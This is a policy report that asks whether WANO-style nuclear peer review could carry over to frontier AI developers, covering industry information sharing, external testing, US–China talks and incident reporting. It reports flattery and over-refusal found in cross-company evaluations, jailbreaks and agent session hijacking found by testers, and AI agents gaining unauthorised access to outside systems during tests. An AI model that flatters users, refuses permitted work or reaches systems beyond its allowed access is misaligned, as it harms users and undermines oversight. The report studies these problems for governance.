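A list of governors doesn't show how well they get on or whether they all attend meetings, but WANO's leaders were still meeting. In October 2025 the board met in Budapest, and the directors of the Moscow, Atlanta, Tokyo and Shanghai offices took part (Armenian NPP's *Participation in the Meetings of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO)* (2025)). World Nuclear News reported that the general meeting in Tokyo in September 2026 drew people from 38 countries, compared with 35 in Abu Dhabi.

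### Sanctions, travel and Western participation

Sanctions could have broken up the association by forbidding members to deal with Rosatom, but governments largely spared Russia's nuclear industry in the first years of the war. In November 2023 Kotin complained that Rosatom was still not under international sanctions (Energoatom's *ZNPP occupation for over 20 months is a gross violation* (2023)). EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, and Hungary, which had hired Rosatom to expand its Paks plant, refused to include nuclear energy, according to *EU nuclear agency sees some Russia imports up again in 2023* (Baczynska 2023). Ukraine was still asking for comprehensive sanctions in January 2026.

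That makes a general ban on Russian membership fees unlikely. Smaller problems are still possible, such as a bank delaying a payment or an employer refusing to let its staff travel to Russia. WANO has published no figures on overdue fees or cancelled reviews. Mitchell, its chairman at the time, told World Nuclear News in 2023 that WANO was looking for "creative ways to accommodate the situation", which suggests that normal arrangements no longer always worked.

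No Western member has publicly announced a cut in its participation. But a company can keep its membership and board seat while quietly no longer lending reviewers for visits to Russia. The repair meeting at Novovoronezh gives a small reason to suspect this, because no participant came from the EU, the United States, Japan or South Korea. The Moscow Centre's 2018 review of Tianwan 4 included people from all four. The comparison is inconclusive because the Novovoronezh meeting was a workshop and the Tianwan visit was a peer review. If the change is general, the Moscow Centre now works less with people from other regions.

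### Was WANO right to stay neutral?

Mitchell defended neutrality by arguing that isolating any operator or plant would not help nuclear safety. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'*, he called unity the key principle behind WANO's success. Expelling Russia's operators would not have freed Zaporizhzhia or shut down any Russian reactors. Foreign operators would have learned less about how Russia runs its plants, and Russian crews would have had fewer outsiders to point out their mistakes. Tianwan's operator might also have had to choose between WANO and the Russian specialists who know its reactors best.

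The case against neutrality has grown stronger during the war. In March 2022 WANO could reasonably distinguish between Rosenergoatom, which runs power stations, and the army that had attacked one. By the end of 2025 Zaporizhzhia was organised as a Rosenergoatom plant, and Rosenergoatom's parent company was seeking licences for the plant's reactors. Rosenergoatom's head still helps set policy for an association that has promised to protect operators from interference. Removing him would probably have meant changing the rules on board seats, but WANO's members can do that.

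WANO could also have kept Rosenergoatom as a member and still named Russia as the attacker. On the day of the attack on Zaporizhzhia, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, condemned the Russian armed forces for it (*Statement on the attack on the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, 2022). A joint statement by two groups of European regulators, ENSREG and WENRA (2026), recalled repeated condemnations of Russia's attacks. WANO's statement for the Chernobyl anniversary in April 2026 still referred only to "military activity".

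These organisations had less to lose than WANO, which needs Russian managers to let its reviewers into their control rooms. Trade bodies do not need that access, and European regulators do not oversee Russian plants. If WANO had blamed Russia, Rosenergoatom might have left, by choice or on its government's orders. Chinese governors might also have found it hard to support a text that named Russia after their government had voted against the IAEA's resolution. Nobody outside the boardroom knows whether anyone threatened to leave.

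WANO was probably right to keep Russian plants in contact with the rest of the industry, because the people who live near them need that contact whatever their government does. It is less clear that WANO had to stay silent about the attacker to do that. The benefit is also hard to measure. Meetings and reviews involving Russian plants continued, but there is no public example of this contact solving a safety problem during the war.

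WANO's Chinese members could need the same arrangements, since CNNC shares the Tokyo Centre with Taiwan Power Company. If a conflict broke out between China and Taiwan, WANO's conduct since 2022 suggests that it would let an operator change centres and try to keep both companies as members. It would have no more power to protect a plant than it had at Zaporizhzhia.

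## What outside review do AI developers accept, and do Chinese firms take part?

Several American AI developers let outsiders test their models, and some of the largest warn one another about threats. But no developer is known to send its staff into another company to watch how it works. Chinese developers take part in very little of this. Three have signed an international set of safety promises and more have signed a Chinese one, but none belongs to the main industry forum.

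### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI companies launched in July 2023. In June 2026 its executive director told an American congressional subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is Elon Musk's company xAI, so the Forum doesn't cover the whole American industry either.

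The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and ways of corrupting training data. The second is threats, including who is trying to break into a model and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

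This agreement involves no inspections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and between firms, so each company decides what to tell the others and breaks no rule by keeping a problem to itself. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. That may well be true, but outsiders have no evidence for it beyond the Forum's own report.

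The agreement also doesn't require anyone to tell a government about an accident. In slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company has a fixed time to tell an authority what went wrong. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) said that a developer can choose to brief officials on a new capability or early results from its own tests. It also called for clearer protections for companies that share information. Companies probably still withhold some information because they lack those protections.

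According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting "distillation" of their models by Chinese companies. Distillation is training one model on another's answers, which can be a cheap way to copy its abilities. A blog post relaying a news report is weak evidence, but if the account is right, members see some Chinese developers as a threat and are unlikely to invite them to join.

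### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published the results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already available to the public, and the testers used them through the same kind of API that customers use. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the models for the other, because filters that block dangerous requests would have hidden how the models themselves behaved.

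The tests found problems in both companies' models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful projects, and that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. The Claude models gave fewer false answers than OpenAI's models but were less useful.

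Both companies deserve credit for publishing criticism of themselves. Anthropic also reported that o3 did as well as its own models or better, which a company looking only for an advantage might have left out. But neither company had to fix anything as a result, and neither promised to repeat the exercise on a schedule.

The arrangement also depended on a relationship that could deteriorate quickly. Wired reported that, at about the same time, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude because it believed OpenAI staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing.

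### Testing by government institutes

Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute, do much of the outside testing of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave CAISI, then under an earlier name, access to major new models before and after release.

The institutes can see more than a customer can. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI said it had given the British testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the usual refusals removed. Testers can use these versions to see what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

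According to the same account, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. By combining them with another trick, an attacker could take over the session about half the time and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic described a similar case that year, in which it redesigned its safeguards after the institutes found a way around them.

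These are the companies' own accounts, and both had reason to choose examples that ended well. The institutes publish some findings and send others only to the developer. Neither institute can order a company to delay a release.

They also mostly test models and safeguards. A tester may find that a model will help with a cyberattack, but is unlikely to learn that managers set the release date before checks were finished.

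### Evaluators inside the company, and auditors

Developers have only begun to accept outside checks of the company itself. Many have published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies had one in May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Only two, Anthropic and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had committed to having an outsider check whether they followed their framework.

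A review of this kind checks only whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Some developers accept outside checks on a narrower subject, the protection of their systems against theft and intrusion. Anthropic is certified under an international standard for information security, and OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls, as Homewood and colleagues note.

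In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could in principle watch people make decisions, which a tester with access only to a finished model cannot do. It is unclear whether either company had let its evaluators in by December. The pledges show only what the companies intend until an evaluator describes what it was able to see.

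On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor for each company. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described it as self-policing, which seems fair because the accord has no legal force. A company could ignore a terrible audit without breaking any law. It is unclear whether any of the six had appointed an auditor by December.

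Unlike the accord, American states can make audits a legal requirement, as Illinois's SB 315 does. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, but does not require an outside audit.

The people who carry out these checks don't come from other AI developers. An auditor may be very good at checking whether a company followed its rules, and an evaluation group may know more about testing than anyone at the company. But neither is likely to have recently run a large training project under deadline and competitive pressure.

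### Where Chinese developers take part

| Arrangement | Chinese participants | Who checks the company or its models |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Nobody. Members share information. |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI | The company, and outsiders if it invites them |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | Mainly the company itself |
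| China's registration of AI services | Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public | Chinese authorities |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | An external auditor, according to the accord |

Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Zhipu AI was among the original 16 signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The commitments ask each company to publish a safety framework and explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders such as governments and academics. A company could therefore involve no outsiders and still comply. None of the three Chinese signatories was among the 12 companies that had published frameworks by May 2025.

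A broader group signed the Chinese commitments, which China's AI Industry Alliance announced in December 2024. The alliance's leading member is a research institute under the industry ministry. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release and be more open about safety. Western developers had already made similar promises. The Chinese commitments don't give foreign companies or institutes any way to check that the signatories are keeping them.

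Chinese developers face compulsory outside review at home. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public generally has to pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, carried announcements of newly registered services in Shanghai and Beijing. Much of the assessment covers the content of a model's output, including political content, so passing it is not good evidence that the model would refuse to help with a cyberattack.

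Foreign bodies have tested Chinese models, but the best-known test involved little if any cooperation. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computers can run the models without the company's permission. CAISI did this and published its results in September 2025. When a common jailbreak was used, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

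The gap is large enough to take seriously, although CAISI is part of the US government and DeepSeek's main competitors are American. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese developer could learn something useful from the report, but it would have learned more if the testers had explained each failure in private and returned to test the corrected version.

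No Chinese developer is publicly known to have given a foreign government's institute a new model before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. The published weights partly make up for this, because outsiders can test them as thoroughly as they like. But they can do so only after release, when the company can no longer take the weights back.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The Chinese and US governments began talking about AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Three days later, China's Commerce Ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Yicai. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott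 Bessent, chaired the dialogue.

Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House used Trump's term, "super intelligence", for the dialogue, while China's State Council called it the China-US AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They otherwise agree closely, though the next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

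On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list those subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out a week later. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant a warning, or what should happen after one.

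A warning without an agreed next step could make things worse. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital's computers in the other, the second government must decide whether it was an accident or an attack. EconoTimes cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for making that decision.

Companies have no announced role in the dialogue or the channel. They would still have to supply most of the information, because a developer will usually know that its model has misbehaved before its government does. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought one likely trigger was an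 AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at the AI platform Hugging Face that summer.

California's reporting law supplies a small part of this, but those reports go to the state, not to the federal government or the Chinese government. A developer would also want to know what its government would pass on, because a useful description of an incident might reveal how its model works or how to repeat the attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to EconoTimes that the countries could start by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

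Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

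It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November a caption to an opinion article by Abiri (2026) in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it only as due that month. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event, so it doesn't show whether the exchange happened.

Putting the dialogue under trade officials let it start early, since they were already meeting, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. The presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later.

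### The nearest thing to a peer review

The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic is the closest to a WANO peer review. It is the only one of these arrangements in which people who build frontier models examined a competitor's work and told the competitor what was wrong with it.

The exercise was still much more limited than a WANO peer review. Each company used its own tests, so they had no common criteria for a good result. Neither company visited the other, interviewed its staff or watched them decide whether a model was ready. The testers could see that GPT-4.1 was too helpful to people with bad intentions, but not whether OpenAI's safety staff had noticed this before release or what their managers had said about it. The companies also tested only a few models that were already on sale, so the exercise had no equivalent of a pre-startup review.

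Unlike a WANO review, the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic had no agreed follow-up, and each company decided for itself what to correct. Embedded evaluators could fill some of these gaps if the companies give them enough access. They would work on site, as WANO reviewers do, but they would not be peers, because they would come from outside groups rather than another developer. Neither arrangement includes a Chinese company.

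## Which features could carry over to frontier AI?

AI developers could start exchanging operating experience reports now, because a company can help its rivals by warning them about a badly run test, with little harm to itself. They could also visit one another, agree on criteria and review models before use, but they would have to adapt these practices from the nuclear industry's versions. A government will probably have to impose near-universal membership and mutual insurance. No group of AI companies has tried the full system, so these judgments depend on why each feature worked in nuclear power and whether AI companies are in a similar position.

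### Is nuclear power a useful comparison?

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology often focus on bombs and treaties rather than power stations. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, with no separate category for peer review between companies.

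Critics of the comparison point out that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still help, because it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Some of the objections matter less for a body modelled on WANO than for a treaty. Private development is awkward for a treaty between governments, but WANO's members are companies. Detection also matters less, because members invite the reviewers. But the speed of change and the disagreement about risks are as serious for peer review as for a treaty.

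*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the main alternative, government inspection. Governments might approve frontier training runs in advance, audit data centres and require independent tests during training, while an international agency monitors the national systems. A company that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips. WANO has no comparable penalty, but its founders needed only a charter that operators were willing to sign, whereas the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to establish.

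### Companies that compete directly

Unlike most nuclear operators, AI developers compete for the same customers. But competition alone did not end peer review in the United States, where the companies that sell nuclear power in competitive markets stayed in INPO. These companies sell identical electricity and mostly bought their reactors from the same few vendors, so a competitor who learns how a plant schedules repairs can't use that to take its customers.

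AI developers are more like the companies designing new kinds of reactor, which have their own products to protect. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reported that some of these reactor companies doubt they need INPO's level of cooperation. Peer review may therefore be easier to establish once an industry has stopped competing over its basic technology, which AI developers are far from doing.

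Nuclear operators also had a commercial reason to cooperate. INPO's Jeff Place told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The commercial benefit is plausible, though a model is fairly weak evidence for it.

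An AI developer likewise earns more from a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes, but little from preventing a rare catastrophe that its customers have never seen. Trout argues that market pressure is weakest for this kind of accident, and that a careless company can free-ride on the reputation of careful ones.

He also describes the unilateralist's curse, a problem that would remain even if every company meant well. Suppose ten companies each decide separately whether a dangerous model is safe to release, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company releases such a model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Experienced staff from another developer could catch some of these mistakes, but fewer if the companies had the same blind spots, as nuclear operators did before Fukushima.

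### Visiting teams and trade secrets

A WANO reviewer can recognise poor maintenance because he has managed maintenance himself, and little of what he sees is worth money to his employer. AI developers could also provide expert reviewers, since they employ nearly all the people who know how to build and run a frontier model. But a reviewer who overheard one remark about a training method could save a competitor months of work.

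Homewood and colleagues considered this danger in their proposal for reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework. They cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also report that in one case an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

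The proposed safeguards against theft by reviewers come from other sensitive industries. A company can vet reviewers as it vets new staff, limit each one to certain files, log what they open, keep documents in a supervised room and escort them around the building. These precautions make theft harder, but they don't help much when an honest reviewer goes back to a rival and remembers what he learned.

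This is one reason why Homewood and colleagues list accountants, law firms, consultants and testing specialists as possible reviewers, rather than competitors. A combined team from an accounting firm and an evaluation group could check a great deal. But it might miss something that someone who had recently run a large training project would notice at once, such as an engineer giving a problem a harmless name to avoid a delay.

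AI developers could reduce the risk by lending people to a neutral organisation for a year or two, instead of sending them directly to a competitor. Trout similarly suggests lending engineers to an insurer that the AI companies own together. The reviewers would need a waiting period before returning to related work, which would be expensive because they are among the industry's best-paid people. Retired or recently departed staff would be cheaper, but their knowledge would soon be out of date.

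The visitors could also avoid the most valuable secrets. A team doesn't need to know how a company trains its models to find out who can postpone a release, how staff report problems or whether anybody checks a test before it begins. Team visits could work in AI with these changes, although the visitors would see less than a WANO team sees at a power station.

### Criteria for models that change within months

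Nuclear operators had decades of practice and similar machines when they wrote down what counts as good work. They also agree on what to measure. Place told Gallier that staff at Oconee, an American plant with three reactors, can compare all three on INPO's digital platform, and head offices can compare their plants with the rest of the industry. The data range from the performance of single components to the number of events.

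AI developers have no comparable set of measurements. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own tests. A common set might have become too easy for the next models. A four-year review cycle would also be too slow for a company that may replace its best model several times between reviews.

Criteria for the company would last longer than criteria for its models. For example:

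- Someone who did not set up a test checks that the model cannot reach systems outside it.
- The people who can postpone a release do not report to the person responsible for the launch date.
- Staff know whom to tell about a safety problem when their manager dismisses it.
- The company checks some months later whether its response to a serious problem worked.

None of these depends on how a particular model works, and a reviewer could test each by watching people and asking questions. These tests wouldn't settle how dangerous a model must be before a company should hold it back. Developers disagree about that, and a well-organised company could still set its limit in the wrong place.

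Homewood and colleagues leave a framework's adequacy to a separate review. To check compliance, they suggest either turning the framework into a list of controls or rating how well established each process is. The more thorough versions of their compliance review would take place every 12 months. WANO goes further by assessing every member against the same criteria. AI developers could develop shared criteria by starting with the parts of their frameworks that already overlap.

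### When does an AI model start up?

A pre-startup review works because a reactor has a clear moment, first criticality, when mistakes become much more dangerous. A new reactor also takes years to build, which leaves time to arrange the review.

The obvious equivalent for an AI model is its public release, but a review at that point may be too late. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites research suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research. The systems could then help build their successors, with people supervising less and less of the work. A team that arrived a week before release would review a model that had already been doing important work for months.

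A better time for the review is when staff first let a new model use tools on the company's own systems. The company knows when this happens, and mistakes become more serious once the model can act without a person approving each action. A second, shorter review could take place before public release, because far more people will try to misuse the model after that.

There would be no time to assemble a new review team for each model, so the same reviewers could examine the company once a year and then look only at what had changed. Even Homewood and colleagues' most thorough option would delay only certain actions, until the company followed its framework in key areas. That resembles WANO's rule for safety-significant findings.

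A review could also make managers overconfident. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise risk if it encourages companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. Reviewers should therefore not issue a certificate that a company can treat as permission to launch, just as WANO doesn't license reactors. Pre-startup review could carry over to AI, but it needs a new starting point and a much faster procedure.

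### How much should the public learn?

WANO keeps its reviews confidential so that staff will speak openly, and that reason probably applies to AI as well. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't told senior managers, but also warn that staff may censor themselves.

Nuclear power also has regulators with their own inspectors, who can find serious problems independently, and this makes confidential peer review less troubling. AI mostly lacks such oversight. Outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate, according to Brundage (2026). They could easily end up having to take the results of a confidential review on trust too.

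A shared reputation led nuclear companies to correct one another, but it can also encourage secrecy. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout recounts that other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity, pressed the two companies to settle, which kept the public from learning more.

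AI developers could keep interviews and technical details private but publish the date of each review, the areas it covered and the reviewers' employers. They could also publish how many serious findings were still open after the agreed deadline, since overdue corrections are harder to excuse than a high total of findings. The total would be a bad measure because a strict team finds more problems than a lenient one and managers would argue over every item.

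The company's board should receive the full report. Unresolved findings that could endanger the public should go to a government body with the power to act on them. Staff would probably be a little more guarded, but AI has so few independent inspectors that complete confidentiality would put the public at too much risk.

### A warning after the first misconfigured test

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during misconfigured tests. Meta's and Google's cases involved the same testing contractor. WANO circulates operating experience reports to prevent an incident at one operator from being repeated at another.

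The reports are useful in nuclear power because many plants have the same equipment, so a fault in one may exist in others. AI developers build different models, but they can hire the same contractors and make the same mistakes when they set up tests. Suppose the first company to discover such a case had warned the others within two weeks. An invented report might read:

> During a security test, a model reached computers that belonged to neither the developer nor its contractor. Both companies believed the test environment had no route to outside systems, and each assumed the other had checked. Nobody monitored the environment's connections during the test. Other developers should pause tests in this contractor's environments until an independent person has checked them. They should also search the records of earlier tests for unexpected outside connections.

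The report leaves out what the model did after it reached the other computers, because another developer doesn't need that to check its own tests. Companies often fear that a safety report will reveal what their model can do, but here they can avoid most of that risk by describing the failed precaution instead.

If a model defeats a barrier that everyone considered sound, other developers need to know that the barrier is no longer enough, even though the warning reveals something about the model's abilities. The developer can still name the barrier in its report without describing how the model defeated it. A neutral office could also combine several companies' reports or remove the developer's name.

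Each party would want to keep something out of the report. The developer would want to hide the unreleased model's name and any hint of its capabilities. The contractor could lose customers if the report named it, and its contracts might forbid it to discuss one customer's tests with another. The owner of the outside computers would want nothing published until it had repaired any weakness. Lawyers for all three would probably object to the sentence about who had failed to check. Yet other developers would most need to know the contractor's name and the check that was missed.

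*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) takes from aviation the lesson that incident reporting should be separate from legal liability. Aviation also keeps investigators independent of airlines and regulators. An AI association could promise not to punish a member for reporting a mistake, but only the law could stop others from using the report in court. That protection should cover the report and not the underlying conduct, or a company could escape responsibility for that conduct by reporting it to its competitors.

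If the second test took place after the first company had understood its mistake, the warning could have prevented another case by letting the contractor fix the environment in time. If both tests had already happened, the warning could still have helped the second company discover and contain the intrusion sooner.

Meta and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they already had a way to warn each other. But a badly configured test doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of information the Forum's agreement covers, and sharing is voluntary. An AI version of WANO's reports would need a category for mistakes in testing and a deadline for reporting them. It would also need someone to check later what each member had done, as WANO's review teams do at power stations.

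Developers could fix part of this problem without creating an association. A contract could require a testing company to tell all its customers about a fault in shared equipment within a few days, without naming the customer that found it.

### Who joins, and through which office?

American nuclear companies have a strong reason to belong to INPO, because their mutual insurer, NEIL, sells policies only to INPO members, as Trout notes. WANO attracted nearly every operator by asking little of them at first. National authorities also license reactors, so they know which companies run them.

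There are few enough frontier AI developers that nearly all of them could join one body, but at present they don't want to. Even the Frontier Model Forum includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. Trout sees the Forum as the possible "germ" of an AI version of INPO but thinks it has a very long way to go. Of these works, his paper comes closest to directly proposing such a body, although he would build it around an insurer.

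Models with published weights widen the gap because outsiders can download them and remove their safety features, which they can't do with a reactor. Ansari points out that a voluntary body can't bind a company that stays outside it or a person who modifies a published model.

Near-universal membership therefore can't carry over to frontier AI yet. A few companies could still start by sharing incident reports and add peer reviews later, which is roughly how WANO developed. But WANO took 17 years to make reviews mandatory, and AI developers may have less time.

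WANO's system of regional centres would also need to change. The centres bring together operators with similar reactors and allow members some political distance from one another, as Ukraine's move from the Moscow centre to the Paris centre showed. An AI association with perhaps twenty members wouldn't need four centres. Two offices, one in the United States and one in China, would be easy to organise, but each might end up reviewing only its own country's companies. A small office in a third country could prevent this if it maintained the common criteria, trained both groups of reviewers and checked a sample of their reports.

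### Chief executives, insurers and regulators

Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that there was "no question that CEO involvement is the key to the success of INPO". A bad private grade from INPO embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers who gain little from his company's troubles. The chief executives of AI companies are also a small group, but a bad grade for one company could help another win its customers and staff.

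Trout also warns that the company that builds the most powerful systems fastest may be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Its chief executive would probably be the least willing to accept a low grade from slower rivals.

AI executives respond to one another in public, as Sam Altman did when he matched Dario Amodei's promise to embed outside evaluators. Public commitments that outsiders can compare may therefore work better than private grades, if someone checks that companies keep them. A private assessment should still go to the company's board, which can replace a chief executive who ignores it.

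Insurance could add financial pressure, but probably not by itself. According to Trout, current AI policies cover small and medium accidents. Insurers he spoke to might cover a catastrophe up to a few hundred million dollars, at a price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit ($18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy). He expects insurers would refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

He therefore proposes a law requiring the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for a short list of catastrophic harms. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through an insurance subsidiary. The government would encourage them to form a mutual insurer and threaten to create a compulsory pool of insurance companies if they didn't. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and could make outside inspection a condition of cover.

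Nuclear history supports part of this argument. From 1975, American reactor owners had to help pay for a large accident at any plant, but only after it happened. They set up INPO and NEIL only after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout thinks paying premiums in advance makes companies watch one another more closely. That is plausible, but the accident gave the owners another strong reason to change at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

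Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owners had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects plants and adjusts its prices to what it finds. Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutual insurers do better on shared risks. It also shows that insurance with inspections can fail to prevent an accident. An AI insurer would also have to price accidents that have never happened. American law caps nuclear companies' liability for radiological damage, as *Catastrophic Liability* explains, and a similar cap for AI would leave the largest losses to victims or taxpayers. Insurance would not work as a voluntary feature, but it might work under a carefully written law.

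INPO can also rely on a regulator that can close a plant. AI regulation is less settled. By August 2026 three American states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). ARI also wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models, using criteria it had not specified. If that is right, the federal government can already stop a release, but developers and reviewers can't prepare for standards they haven't seen. ARI is campaigning for Congress to set minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework, so its description of the present system needs some caution.

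Ansari gives a reason not to leave safety to industry alone. He rates 20 technical controls on deployed AI models, including usage records, output filters and off-switches, under four kinds of governance. He calls a control a "lever" if it is central to what the people in charge can do.

In this scheme, cloud and marketplace platforms have ten controls, national regulators seven, international agreements five and industry self-regulation one, which is access to a model's written reasoning. Companies handle that access so differently that a single legal rule would be difficult, but they could agree on a common practice. Three controls can't work under self-regulation in this scheme because they produce technical certificates that a trusted outsider must check.

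This result is only limited evidence against peer review. Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certification body, and accepts that industry arrangements with independent auditors could score higher. The ratings are also one researcher's judgement, and they cover technical controls, not visits between companies. They support adding an independent certifier. WANO is not one, because operators govern it.

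As Trout acknowledges, a private system could also leave the government with too little expertise of its own. Regulators could avoid this by sending their own staff to some reviews and publishing the standards that apply when a company fails to correct a serious problem.

### The ten features compared

| Feature | What made it work in nuclear power | Does AI meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
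| Visiting practitioners | Reviewers know the work, and their employers gain few secrets | The experts exist, but they work for close rivals | Needs changes |
| Shared criteria | Long experience with similar machines | For how a company works, partly. For dangerous capabilities, no. | Needs changes |
| Confidentiality | Staff speak openly, and regulators have their own information | Staff might speak openly, but outsiders have few other sources | Needs changes |
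| Review before start-up | A clear moment when the danger increases | There are several such moments, and they come quickly | Needs changes |
| Operating experience reports | Members have the same equipment and problems | Yes, especially in testing | Carries over |
| Near-universal membership | Known operators, low initial demands and, for INPO, a link to insurance | Few companies, but deep divisions and published models | Fails for now |
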